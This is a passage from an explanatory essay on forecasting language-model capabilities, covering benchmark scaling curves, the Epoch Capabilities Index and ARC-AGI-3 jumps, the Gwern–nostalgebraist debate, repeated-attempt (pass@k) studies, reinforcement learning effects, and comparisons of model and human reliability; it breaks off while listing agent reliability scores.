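Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran its own test with more data in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). The group used 36 models from 11 families, covering a 100,000-fold range of training computation. It hid the scores of the models with the lowest loss, fitted S-curves to the remaining scores, and compared the curves' predictions with the hidden scores.

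When predicting overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in computation, the average error was 6 percentage points, and it grew with larger increases. Single tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but some errors were far larger, particularly on multiple-choice tasks. The method still beat guessing and a simple average for each task. Vance was right that single tasks are hard to predict from a few models, but "impossible" was too strong.

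A 6-point error in the predicted score matters more near the top of the curve than in the middle. In the invented example above, a tenfold increase in computation raises the score by 32 points in the middle of the curve, so a 6-point error there means misjudging the computation needed by a factor of about 1.5. Between 83% and 96%, the same error means a factor of nearly 3. Human level is often near the top, where a good prediction of the score can still be a poor prediction of when models will reach human level.

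Epoch AI also forecast that models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench, which it treated as human level, at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations of training computation, with about a 90% chance by 5 × 10²⁶. Models seem to have needed less. GPT-4 scored 83.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, the subset behind Epoch's overall curve, according to figures Anthropic published when it launched Claude 3 in March 2024. Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of the forecast amount, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 three months before the forecast came out.

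Results for open models support the same conclusion. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the scores that the best models reach at each level of computation, using thousands of models that anyone can download. Its estimate for BIG-Bench Hard is 70% at 10²⁴ operations, one-sixtieth of the computation at which Epoch expected 80%. Neither comparison is exact, because GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before answering, which tends to raise scores, and Zhang's estimate describes the top 2% of models at each level of computation. The forecast was too cautious, but it was accurate to within a factor of a few.

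Skilled forecasters did no better over the same period. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which they predicted that the best MMLU score would rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022. It reached 68%. Their task was harder in one respect, because they also had to guess how large the next models would be.

### Skipping the loss

Errors in the two-step method can compound. A small mistake in the predicted loss becomes a large mistake in the score wherever the S-curve is steep. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, therefore predicted scores directly from computation. They work at Apple, where they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. Their formula is

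−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the score after adjusting for guessing, C is the training computation, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. If α were 0.2, a model scoring 10% would go to 23%, 40%, 56% and 69% with successive tenfold increases in computation. This formula also produces an S-curve, but with only two numbers to fit.

The formula was fitted to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across 12 benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of grade-school maths problems called GSM8K. In a direct comparison, the average error was 1.5 points for the formula and 4.4 to 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often fitted the existing models better but were less accurate when extrapolated.

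These results are good, but they extrapolate only a short way. Krajewski and colleagues used only models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores varied too much to fit. The curves also depend on the training text. Models trained only on ordinary web pages stayed at chance on code and maths even with more computation, so their scores did not indicate the progress that a better mixture of text produced.

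There may be no single formula that suits every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that performance on some tasks improves steadily with scale, while on others it levels off or gets worse. The paper replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the past scores of many models. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-curves.

All of these methods extrapolate from earlier progress, so they can't be used on a task where every small model scores zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by giving the model part of a worked solution, either the opening or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. Even weak models then get some problems right, and the score rises smoothly as the hint grows.

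A bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model, so van Adrichem and colleagues could fit one S-curve to model size and hint size together, then set the hint to zero to predict how a large model would do on the original test. They tried this on GSM8K with a series of models called Delphi, whose scores without hints stayed near zero until about 10²² training operations. They used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each word. They used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of one trained with 10²³. The prediction was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%.

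| Forecast | Increase in computation | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall benchmark scores | 10× | 6 |
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct formula | up to 6.7× | 1.5 |
| Two-step method on the same models | up to 6.7× | 4.4–4.7 |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, with hints, GSM8K | 1,000× | under 3 |
| Same models without hints | 1,000× | 13 |

Across several model families and three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The method requires a worked solution or a stronger model, which nobody has for an unsolved research problem. Each forecast also covers only one family of models trained in the same way, and companies rarely train their next release the same way as the last.

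### How much computation would humanlike text take?

Benchmarks cover only the tasks that someone has turned into a test. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to predict human-level performance from loss without using any benchmark. They start from the idea that if an expert can't distinguish a model's work from a skilled person's, even over a long stretch, the model must be about as competent as that person.

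Imagine a judge who knows exactly how likely each next token is in human writing and in the model's writing. Call these probabilities p and q. Each token multiplies the odds that the text is human by p/q, which adds ln(p/q) to the logarithm of the odds. Over human text, the average of −ln q is the model's loss, and the average of −ln p is the entropy of the text, the part of it that no predictor could anticipate. The evidence therefore builds up at an average rate of

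loss − entropy

per token. To reach odds of F to 1, the judge needs a total of ln F, which takes about

ln F / (loss − entropy)

tokens. With a gap of 0.01 and odds of 100 to 1, that is 4.6/0.01, or about 460 tokens, which is less than a page of text.

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge needs some constant multiple of the ideal judge's tokens, and their rough guess is that this multiple is probably between 10 and 290. They also guess that a model's text must remain convincing for probably between 3,000 and 140,000 tokens before the model counts as transformative. If a human judge needs 50 times as many tokens as the ideal one, a model whose text holds up for 10,000 tokens before the judge reaches odds of 100 to 1 needs a gap of about 0.023.

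The scaling law then gives the computation needed to reach a given gap. With the constants that DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla, the gap shrinks roughly as C^(−0.15), where C is the training computation, so producing text that stays convincing for ten times as long takes about 3 million times as much computation. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take around 6 × 10³² operations, about a billion times what Chinchilla used. On this account, models should first produce convincing text the length of a tweet, then a short blog post, a scientific paper and eventually a book.

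Barnett and Besiroglu present this as an upper bound, because a model can be good at a task without doing it the way a person would. For example, a program can play Go brilliantly and still be easy to distinguish from a human player. The bound may be extremely loose, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and no developer has used anywhere near 10³² operations.

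The bound also depends on the entropy of text and the scaling exponent, and nobody knows either well. Researchers estimate the entropy from the level at which the fitted loss curve flattens out, which is far beyond any real model. When the gap is 0.01, an error of 0.01 in that level is as big as the gap. If the exponent were 0.18 instead of 0.15, text that is convincing for ten times as long would take about 360,000 times the computation rather than millions of times.

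The loss measures how well the model predicts human text, but the judge reads the model's text. The two rates of evidence are close when the model's errors are small and evenly spread, but can differ widely when it makes rare blunders. Suppose the model writes exactly like a person, except that one token in a hundred is something no person would ever write. The gap is still about 0.01, but the ideal judge will catch the model after 100 tokens on average, not 460. A model with a low loss can therefore still make occasional errors that reveal it as a model or ruin its work. A human judge might also miss a fatal flaw in a long proof, so text that passes for an expert's could still be wrong.

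Barnett and Besiroglu call the estimate highly speculative and untested. They suggest measuring how quickly trained readers detect model text, and trying the method on games such as chess, where researchers know how much computation it took to reach mastery. Without such tests, the bound is mainly useful for showing that long, consistently good work should be much harder to produce than short passages.

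### A steady index and a sudden jump

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from published scores. According to Epoch AI, the best model's index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024.

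That line has been fairly accurate. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and adding 14 points a year gives 167 for November 2026. The record that month was 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). Progress was about half a year ahead of the line.

Scores on one new test did not follow a straight line over the same period. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all of these games. The best models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

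| 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | under 1% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The May figure comes from a blog post, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* (2026), whose author was surprised by how low the scores were. The Decoder (2026) reported the August score, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the September one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's result for November. The index's trend line rises about 5 points from May to September. Nobody who saw the 0.43% score in May could have fitted a curve that reliably predicted a score above 60% for the next big release.

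A model's score depends partly on the software around it, which controls its tools and what it remembers between steps. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) stresses that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the standard one. The Decoder attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to a setup that discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The summer's low scores are therefore a questionable measure of what the models could do. GPT-6 Astra is still a large advance even with the standard setup. ARC Prize also found that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

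Both records can be accurate, because averaging smooths out jumps in the index much as it does in the loss. Suppose there are 40 benchmarks, and a new model gains 60 points on one of them and 2 points on each of the others. The average gain is about 3.5 points. If a different benchmark jumps with each release, no one can predict the next one from the history of the average. The index isn't a plain average, but it dilutes single results in a similar way. It also tracks only the best model so far, so a disappointing release doesn't lower it.

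The line's straightness also depends partly on how Epoch built the scale. A 14-point gain represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the index only if the same S-shaped curve fits every benchmark. Researchers keep adding tests that are hard but not impossible for current models, and a different choice of tests could bend the line. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than the distances between them.

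In principle, the index could predict results on individual benchmarks. A forecaster would use a benchmark's difficulty and the steepness of its curve to find when the trend will reach the capability the benchmark requires. But estimating either number takes scores from the rising part of the curve, and ARC-AGI-3 had none until August.

### New methods as well as larger models

Developers change how they train models, and a curve fitted to computation doesn't account for that. The biggest recent change, training models to reason at length before answering, shows up clearly in the index. Since September 2024 the frontier has advanced at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and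 a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

Extending the older pace of 8 points a year from o1-mini would have given a prediction of about 154 for November 2026, which is 20 points too low. The earlier scores gave no sign of this error. OpenAI likewise says GPT-6 Astra came from work on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as on the initial training, so its leap on ARC-AGI-3 can't be attributed to scale alone.

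New methods help some tasks more than others, which gives forecasters some idea of where to trust the curves. Zhang and colleagues used older models to estimate the best attainable score for a given amount of computation, then checked these limits against later models that had used similar amounts. The limits held on four of six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard and a harder version of MMLU. The limit kept rising on difficult maths problems and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions.

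They also found that after initial training alone, models already scored close to the best attainable on tests of knowledge. They scored far below it on maths and instruction-following, so later training could add much more. Computation is therefore a reasonable guide to when models will pass a test of knowledge. A forecast based on computation alone is more likely to be too late for tasks that a computer can check, such as maths problems, because developers can use those checks to train the next model.

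## Does occasional humanlike output mean general capability is near?

Much of the excitement about GPT-3 came from single outputs, such as a good poem, a parody or a short program that worked. People who shortened their timelines after reading them were relying on an argument like this:

1. A good sample shows that the ability is in the model.
2. More scale or better training makes good samples frequent.
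3. A model that often succeeds across a wide range of tasks has general capability.

If developers can afford the necessary scale and training within a few years, general capability is near.

### Gwern's case

Gwern made the best-known version of this argument in 2020. He thought a success was much more informative than a failure, since a failure might only mean the prompt was bad.

To support the second premise, Gwern described what a model has to learn as its loss falls. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits per character. Knowing which letters are common gets it to about 5 bits, and knowing English words gets it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. Gwern estimated that people need about 0.7 bits, and argued that the remaining gap consists of everything the model still gets wrong, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character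 in a story is still alive.

These mistakes hardly affect the loss. A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random does less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always chooses correctly, though any reader would notice the difference. Gwern therefore expected a small further fall in loss to bring a large gain in ability. On this view, human decisions are similar, because nearly everyone handles the ordinary ones well, but one bad choice among millions can put a person in jail.

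Before GPT-3, Gwern doubted the argument because, even if a perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, training one might take more text than exists. But GPT-3 could do far more than GPT-2 with, by Gwern's figures, about half the loss (1.73, down from 3.3). Most of that drop comes from mixing units, since the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 is in nats, and a nat is 1.44 bits. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. The correction helps Gwern's case, because the scaling law Gwern used predicts a further fall of 28% for a thousand times more computation, about as large as the fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Gwern admitted to having no idea what abilities that further fall would bring.

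### nostalgebraist's objection

nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted most of this. The blogger, who had read tens of thousands of model outputs while running a bot on Tumblr, agreed that loss would keep falling and that predicting text perfectly would take a large fraction of all human abilities. He denied that any feasible increase in scale would make models smarter fast enough to matter. Most of the important abilities might lie in a tiny sliver of loss just above the entropy of text, and reaching it could take one more tenfold increase in computation or a hundred of them.

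Gwern and nostalgebraist both thought the deepest abilities might come last. Gwern took this to mean that each small reduction in loss was valuable, while nostalgebraist thought it meant those abilities could be very far away. By Gwern's formula, halving GPT-3's loss would take nearly two million times more computation, but nobody knew whether the useful abilities required anywhere near that much.

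nostalgebraist thought that scale mostly removes noise from abilities that small models already have. GPT-2 could write convincingly for a little while before producing something absurd, and GPT-3 could go on for longer before doing the same. In one GPT-3 sample, a plot summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies, turns up alive in hospital, and then the text becomes a cheerful film review. He predicted that GPT-4 would make such mistakes less often.

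He also pointed to BERT-Large, an older Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. On most of the tests in OpenAI's paper, BERT-Large did about as well after training on examples of each task as GPT-3 did from a prompt with a few examples. Either GPT-3 had abilities that the prompts didn't bring out, or its extra size had added very little.

Prompts make it harder to compare models of different sizes, because a model has to work out what the user wants as well as do it, and larger models are better at both. Suppose two models can each do a task 80% of the time once they have understood the request, but the smaller one understands it half the time and the larger one 95% of the time. They will score 40% and 76%, and the larger model will seem nearly twice as able. Prompted scores can therefore understate what models can do and exaggerate how much scale improves their ability at the task.

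The researcher janus, whose experiments nostalgebraist relied on, had found that when GPT-3 was given no examples and failed to translate French, it often hadn't attempted a translation. In a reply to the essay, janus added that GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28% of the time from a plain English description, 50% with ten examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like Python documentation.

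janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort but couldn't always access the ability. nostalgebraist suspected that it was averaging over many half-remembered programming tutorials and had no method that would work on a list of any length. Success on five numbers is compatible with both explanations, though a test on fifty might separate them. A good sample shows that the model can handle that instance, which may be much narrower than the ability a reader credits it with.

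When a person tunes the prompt and picks the best samples, the test measures the person and the model together. Gwern read about five GPT-3 poems for each one worth showing, and it was Gwern who judged which were good. Without that selection, readers would have seen all five.

nostalgebraist compared the remaining failures to getting half of a maths test wrong. A student usually does this by knowing half of the material, or by getting tired. A model may fail at random, or because the question says "solve for x" where "find x" would have worked, or because it is imitating a student who makes mistakes. Repeated attempts can overcome random failures, and training that rewards right answers discourages the imitation. Neither helps with material that the model never learned.

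### How his predictions turned out

nostalgebraist wrote the essay in July 2021, and when he published it that November he no longer endorsed all of it. He had written that abilities almost never appear suddenly with scale, before he learned that early results from BIG-Bench included jumps at around 100 billion parameters. He had also claimed that nobody knew what GPT models could really do, and withdrew this after reading about P-tuning, a method that learns a good prompt from examples and made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. And he hadn't considered janus's point that a small gain on each step can suddenly make a long task feasible.

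He expected larger models to have a large impact, which they have. But he also expected them to be weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and wrote that "little will come of it." This was wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished maths problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the 290 problems in the three main tiers in a single run. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro each scored about 87% on a corrected version, according to Digital Applied (2026), and models have since helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

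In his defence, he was forecasting the effect of making text predictors larger, and today's models are also trained heavily on problems with checkable answers. He told janus that his own reasoning alternates between a "babbler" that produces ideas and a "critic" that rejects most of them, whereas GPT-3 couldn't take back a bad argument once it had started one. This gap was real, but he was wrong to expect it to last, since reasoning models can to some extent notice a mistake in their written reasoning and start again.

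Gwern did better on this point, asking in 2020 whether GPT-3 would lead to models 100 times larger, trained on video and images as well as text, at the core of agents trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. An editor's note from October 2025 gives the answer as "Roughly, yes."

### What repeated attempts show

The easiest way to test the first premise is to give a model many attempts at each task and measure pass@k. This is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all tasks, where p is the model's success rate on each task.

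*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured how many problems models solved at least once when given up to 10,000 attempts at each. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from GitHub, with one attempt, and 56% with 250 attempts. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training text contained less code.

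A model that gets many attempts can also succeed by luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 57% of a sample of competition maths problems at least once in 10,000 attempts, up from 0.27% on a single attempt. Many of the answers are short numbers, and a program guessing random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 would almost certainly guess any given one within 10,000 attempts. Code is harder to get right by luck, but only if the tests are reliable. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) notes that for 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests can give different verdicts on the same answer.

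On a single task, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Average success over a benchmark usually improves much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this to a small number of very hard tasks. Four invented tasks show how it works:

| Attempts | Task with p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
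|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Each task's success rate goes from very low to nearly 100% over a few rows, but the average climbs steadily because harder tasks start to improve as easier ones approach 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, then −log(pass@k) shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). With b = 0.5, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(pass@k) by a factor of about three.

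A smoothly rising curve doesn't show that the model could do everything on the list with enough attempts. If the benchmark had a fifth task with a success rate of exactly zero, the average would level off at 80%, but the first thousand attempts would give little sign of it. The 2026 paper *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* shows that results from n attempts per problem can't by themselves determine pass@k for k larger than n, even with unlimited problems.

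GPT-5's gains from repeated runs on FrontierMath began to level off. It solved 46% of the problems in at least one of 32 runs, and each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the doubling before. Epoch AI then gave the model 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. Together, all the runs Epoch had collected from many models solved 57% of the problems. Epoch guessed that the total would stay below 70% even with more runs of the same models.

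Without a checker, many of these extra successes are useless. Brown and colleagues found that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 attempts at each maths problem to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best score from choosing an answer by majority vote or with a model trained to judge answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting stops improving because models repeat their mistakes. In *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), 256 attempts at a problem typically produced about 13 different answers. The most common answer was right for about 45% of problems, though the right answer appeared at least once for nearly 90%.

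Models can do part of the choosing themselves. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, collected 32 attempts by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, at each of 100 command-line tasks. At least one attempt succeeded on 85% of tasks, and a random attempt succeeded 42% of the time. When the small model chose among its own attempts, it picked a successful one on 54% of tasks. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, did so on 65%. Even GLM-5.2 made only about half the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have made, so the person choosing the best samples contributes a good deal.

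### How training turns rare success into usual success

Reinforcement learning on checked answers gives developers a way to put the checker into training, so that users don't need it afterwards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a common version, which works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, say eight.
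2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

If one answer in eight is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4, so the model learns most from its rare success. As successes become more common, more groups contain one, and learning speeds up.

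If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A group of eight contains at least one success 57% of the time if the model's success rate is 10%, 8% of the time if it is 1%, and 0.08% of the time if it is 0.01%. So this training can quickly improve an ability the model already shows occasionally, but it gives the model almost nothing to learn from when the ability is extremely rare or absent.

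### New abilities, or old ones made frequent?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than make a model's existing successes more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training on maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

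Histograms from Yue and colleagues show that training increased the number of problems with success rates near 100% and reduced the number with rates of 10% or 20%, but also increased the number with a rate of zero. So training made some rare successes common and eliminated others. To check that the untrained models weren't just guessing, the researchers read their reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems they had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25.

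Newer experiments mostly agree about small models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 2.1 points with one attempt per problem, but the untrained version solved more problems with 64 attempts. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), a new method for choosing practice problems raised pass^16 from 12.8% to 15.1%. The trained models solved about 36 problems that the untrained model never solved, but two runs of the same training differed by about 32 such problems, so most of the 36 were due to chance.

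Most of the problems the model learned to solve reliably in that experiment were ones it had already solved in 12 to 15 of 16 attempts before training. This weakens the second premise a little, because going from usually right to always right was much easier than going from rarely right to usually right.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a model's answers reinforcement learning had changed. The training had raised the model's success rate on competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

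The 4% figure probably understates how much training contributed. The untrained model wouldn't have made those choices on its own, and substituting its own first choice at the same points recovered much less. Making its most likely outputs even more likely throughout also gave no consistent gain on these problems. One changed word can redirect everything after it, and the answers with substitutions were nearly twice as long as the untrained model's. The trained model used "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 before training, but fixed rules for inserting such words didn't reproduce the benefit. The model seems to have learned when to reconsider, which is part of what nostalgebraist's critic does.

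Others argue that enough small improvements amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on simple skills it already has can produce complex solutions it didn't produce before. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. In a test with 256 attempts, this would almost certainly look like a new ability, even though the model could already do each step more often than not.

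In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues chose 20 problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, showed it a stronger model's solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the untrained models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method expanded what the model could do, but much of the gain probably came from the worked solutions. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's reasoning extends the range of problems a model can solve.

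None of these experiments used a frontier model, and frontier developers may train for much longer and on a wider range of problems. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that a model might gain new abilities from more training, or from practice in which it acts and sees the results over many steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the result depends on how close the untrained model is to solving the task.

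### A noisy ability or a missing one?

The second premise is strong for tasks that a program can check and the model already solves fairly often. Developers know how to make those successes more frequent, and can train the skills separately when the whole task is too hard. The first premise is sound if the success is unlikely to come from luck and the claimed ability is no broader than the test. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of FrontierMath's hardest problems, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work.

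The third premise is the weakest, because the impressive samples come from tasks at which models already sometimes succeed. Making those successes more frequent doesn't enable models to do the other tasks, and the method works best where answers are easy to check. A forecaster who infers general capability from good samples needs evidence that there are few important tasks at which models always fail.

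The most useful test is to give a model many attempts at a task, with varied prompts and a checker that it can't satisfy by guessing. Even a few successes suggest that the model can do the task, though unreliably. Failures are harder to interpret. If a model fails all of 32 attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 9%. With 10,000 failed attempts, that limit falls to 0.03%. Changing how the model generates its answers can also reveal an ability. In *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026), six attempts by a more systematic method solved 10% to 29% of the maths problems that models had failed in six random attempts.

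The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for such tests. On one task in Suvarna and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success at 88% and then failed all 32 attempts. A developer would learn more from a short period of reinforcement learning. If the success rate climbs, the model probably had the ability but used it unreliably, whereas if the rate stays at zero until the model sees worked solutions, it probably lacked something the task requires.

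Epoch AI suggests recording which of a benchmark's problems any model has ever solved, then checking whether later gains come from those problems or from the others. Gains on problems already solved are improvements in reliability, and gains on the others suggest new abilities. New abilities may not explain all of the rise on FrontierMath, from 57% ever solved in October 2025 to about 87% in ordinary scoring by June 2026. Digital Applied reports that the new version corrected 135 of the 338 problems and removed twelve, and that scores rose across the board. Some of the problems that had seemed out of reach were faulty, so a failure should count as a missing ability only if somebody else has solved the task.

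## How reliable are models compared with people?

Before handing a task over to a model, people need to know whether it will be as reliable as a person. Alyssa Vance argued in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) that human reliability is a very high standard to meet. She thought this largely explained why self-driving cars were still stuck in testing while image and text generators improved so quickly.

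The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles of driving. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in ten billion decisions, or ten nines of reliability. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine and 99% is two. Vance's rough estimates were about nine nines for airline pilots and eight for cosmetic surgeons. Redwood Research, an AI safety group studying worst-case performance, had got its text generators to about 99.997%, or four and a half nines.

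Vance also claimed that each additional nine of reliability typically takes about as much engineering effort as the last. If so, a team that had reached four and a half nines would still have more than half of the work ahead of it.

The number of nines depends heavily on the unit, though. The same death rate gives ten nines per decision, eight per mile and seven per ten-mile trip. Likewise, if an agent completes 90% of its tasks, and each task requires a thousand correct steps, it has one nine per task and about four per step. Comparing a driver's nines per decision with a model's nines per task would make the model look far less reliable than it is.

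### How people avoid disasters

Most of the replies to Vance accepted that people rarely cause disasters, but questioned how much of the credit belongs to the people.

Some commenters pointed out that most bad decisions on the road do no harm because the driver has time to correct them. One had read that pilots make an error about every six minutes, and then have time to notice and fix it. Suppose a driver gets one decision in a thousand wrong and fails to correct one mistake in a thousand. Suppose also that other drivers, crash barriers and airbags prevent a death in all but one in ten thousand of the remaining cases. The result is one death in ten billion decisions, from a driver with only three nines per decision. (The real layers aren't independent, since a drunk driver makes more mistakes and also corrects fewer of them.)

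Engineers supply some of the layers of protection against human error. One commenter described tests in which drivers steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more, because the joystick made it easier to give an extreme input by accident. Surgeons have made surgery much less deadly with better tools, procedures and training. Jobs have also evolved around the mistakes people tend to make, so there may be nothing in place to catch the different mistakes a machine makes.

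Another reader answered that even if people's reliability comes from their training and procedures rather than being inborn, they are still more reliable than an AI that can't use these, and should keep the job. That is a good argument about whom to employ today, but it is weaker as a forecast, because someone could redesign the job around the AI's mistakes, and the AI might then need far fewer than ten nines of reliability.

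A third objection was that Vance's figures weren't comparable, because those for models mostly count wrong answers and those for drivers count deaths. A driver who sees something unfamiliar ahead only has to slow down, not classify it correctly. One commenter guessed that existing networks for reading handwritten digits could reach six or seven nines if they could answer "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of digits. Another reader eventually accepted this for digits, but doubted it would be so easy on more complicated tasks.

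If the objection is right, a model could be about as safe as a person without being as accurate, as long as it can detect when it is likely to be wrong and its mistakes are mild or easy to undo. An average success rate doesn't measure how well a model detects its likely mistakes, or how serious or reversible they are.

### Testing agents for more than accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure the reliability of AI agents directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define reliability, and turned the common elements into tests for agents. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks.

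Rabanser and colleagues used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set, each with a short factual answer that an agent can find by browsing the web, reading files or running code. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds under the airline's rules. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

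Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. It also attempted five rewordings of the task, which GPT-4o had written to imitate the typos and sentence fragments of real users. In further runs, the researchers injected faults such as timeouts and server errors, or changed the format of the data. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. The researchers turned all this into four scores between 0 and 1:

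- Consistency is how similar an agent's repeated runs are, in their outcomes, in the actions it takes and in the time and money it uses.
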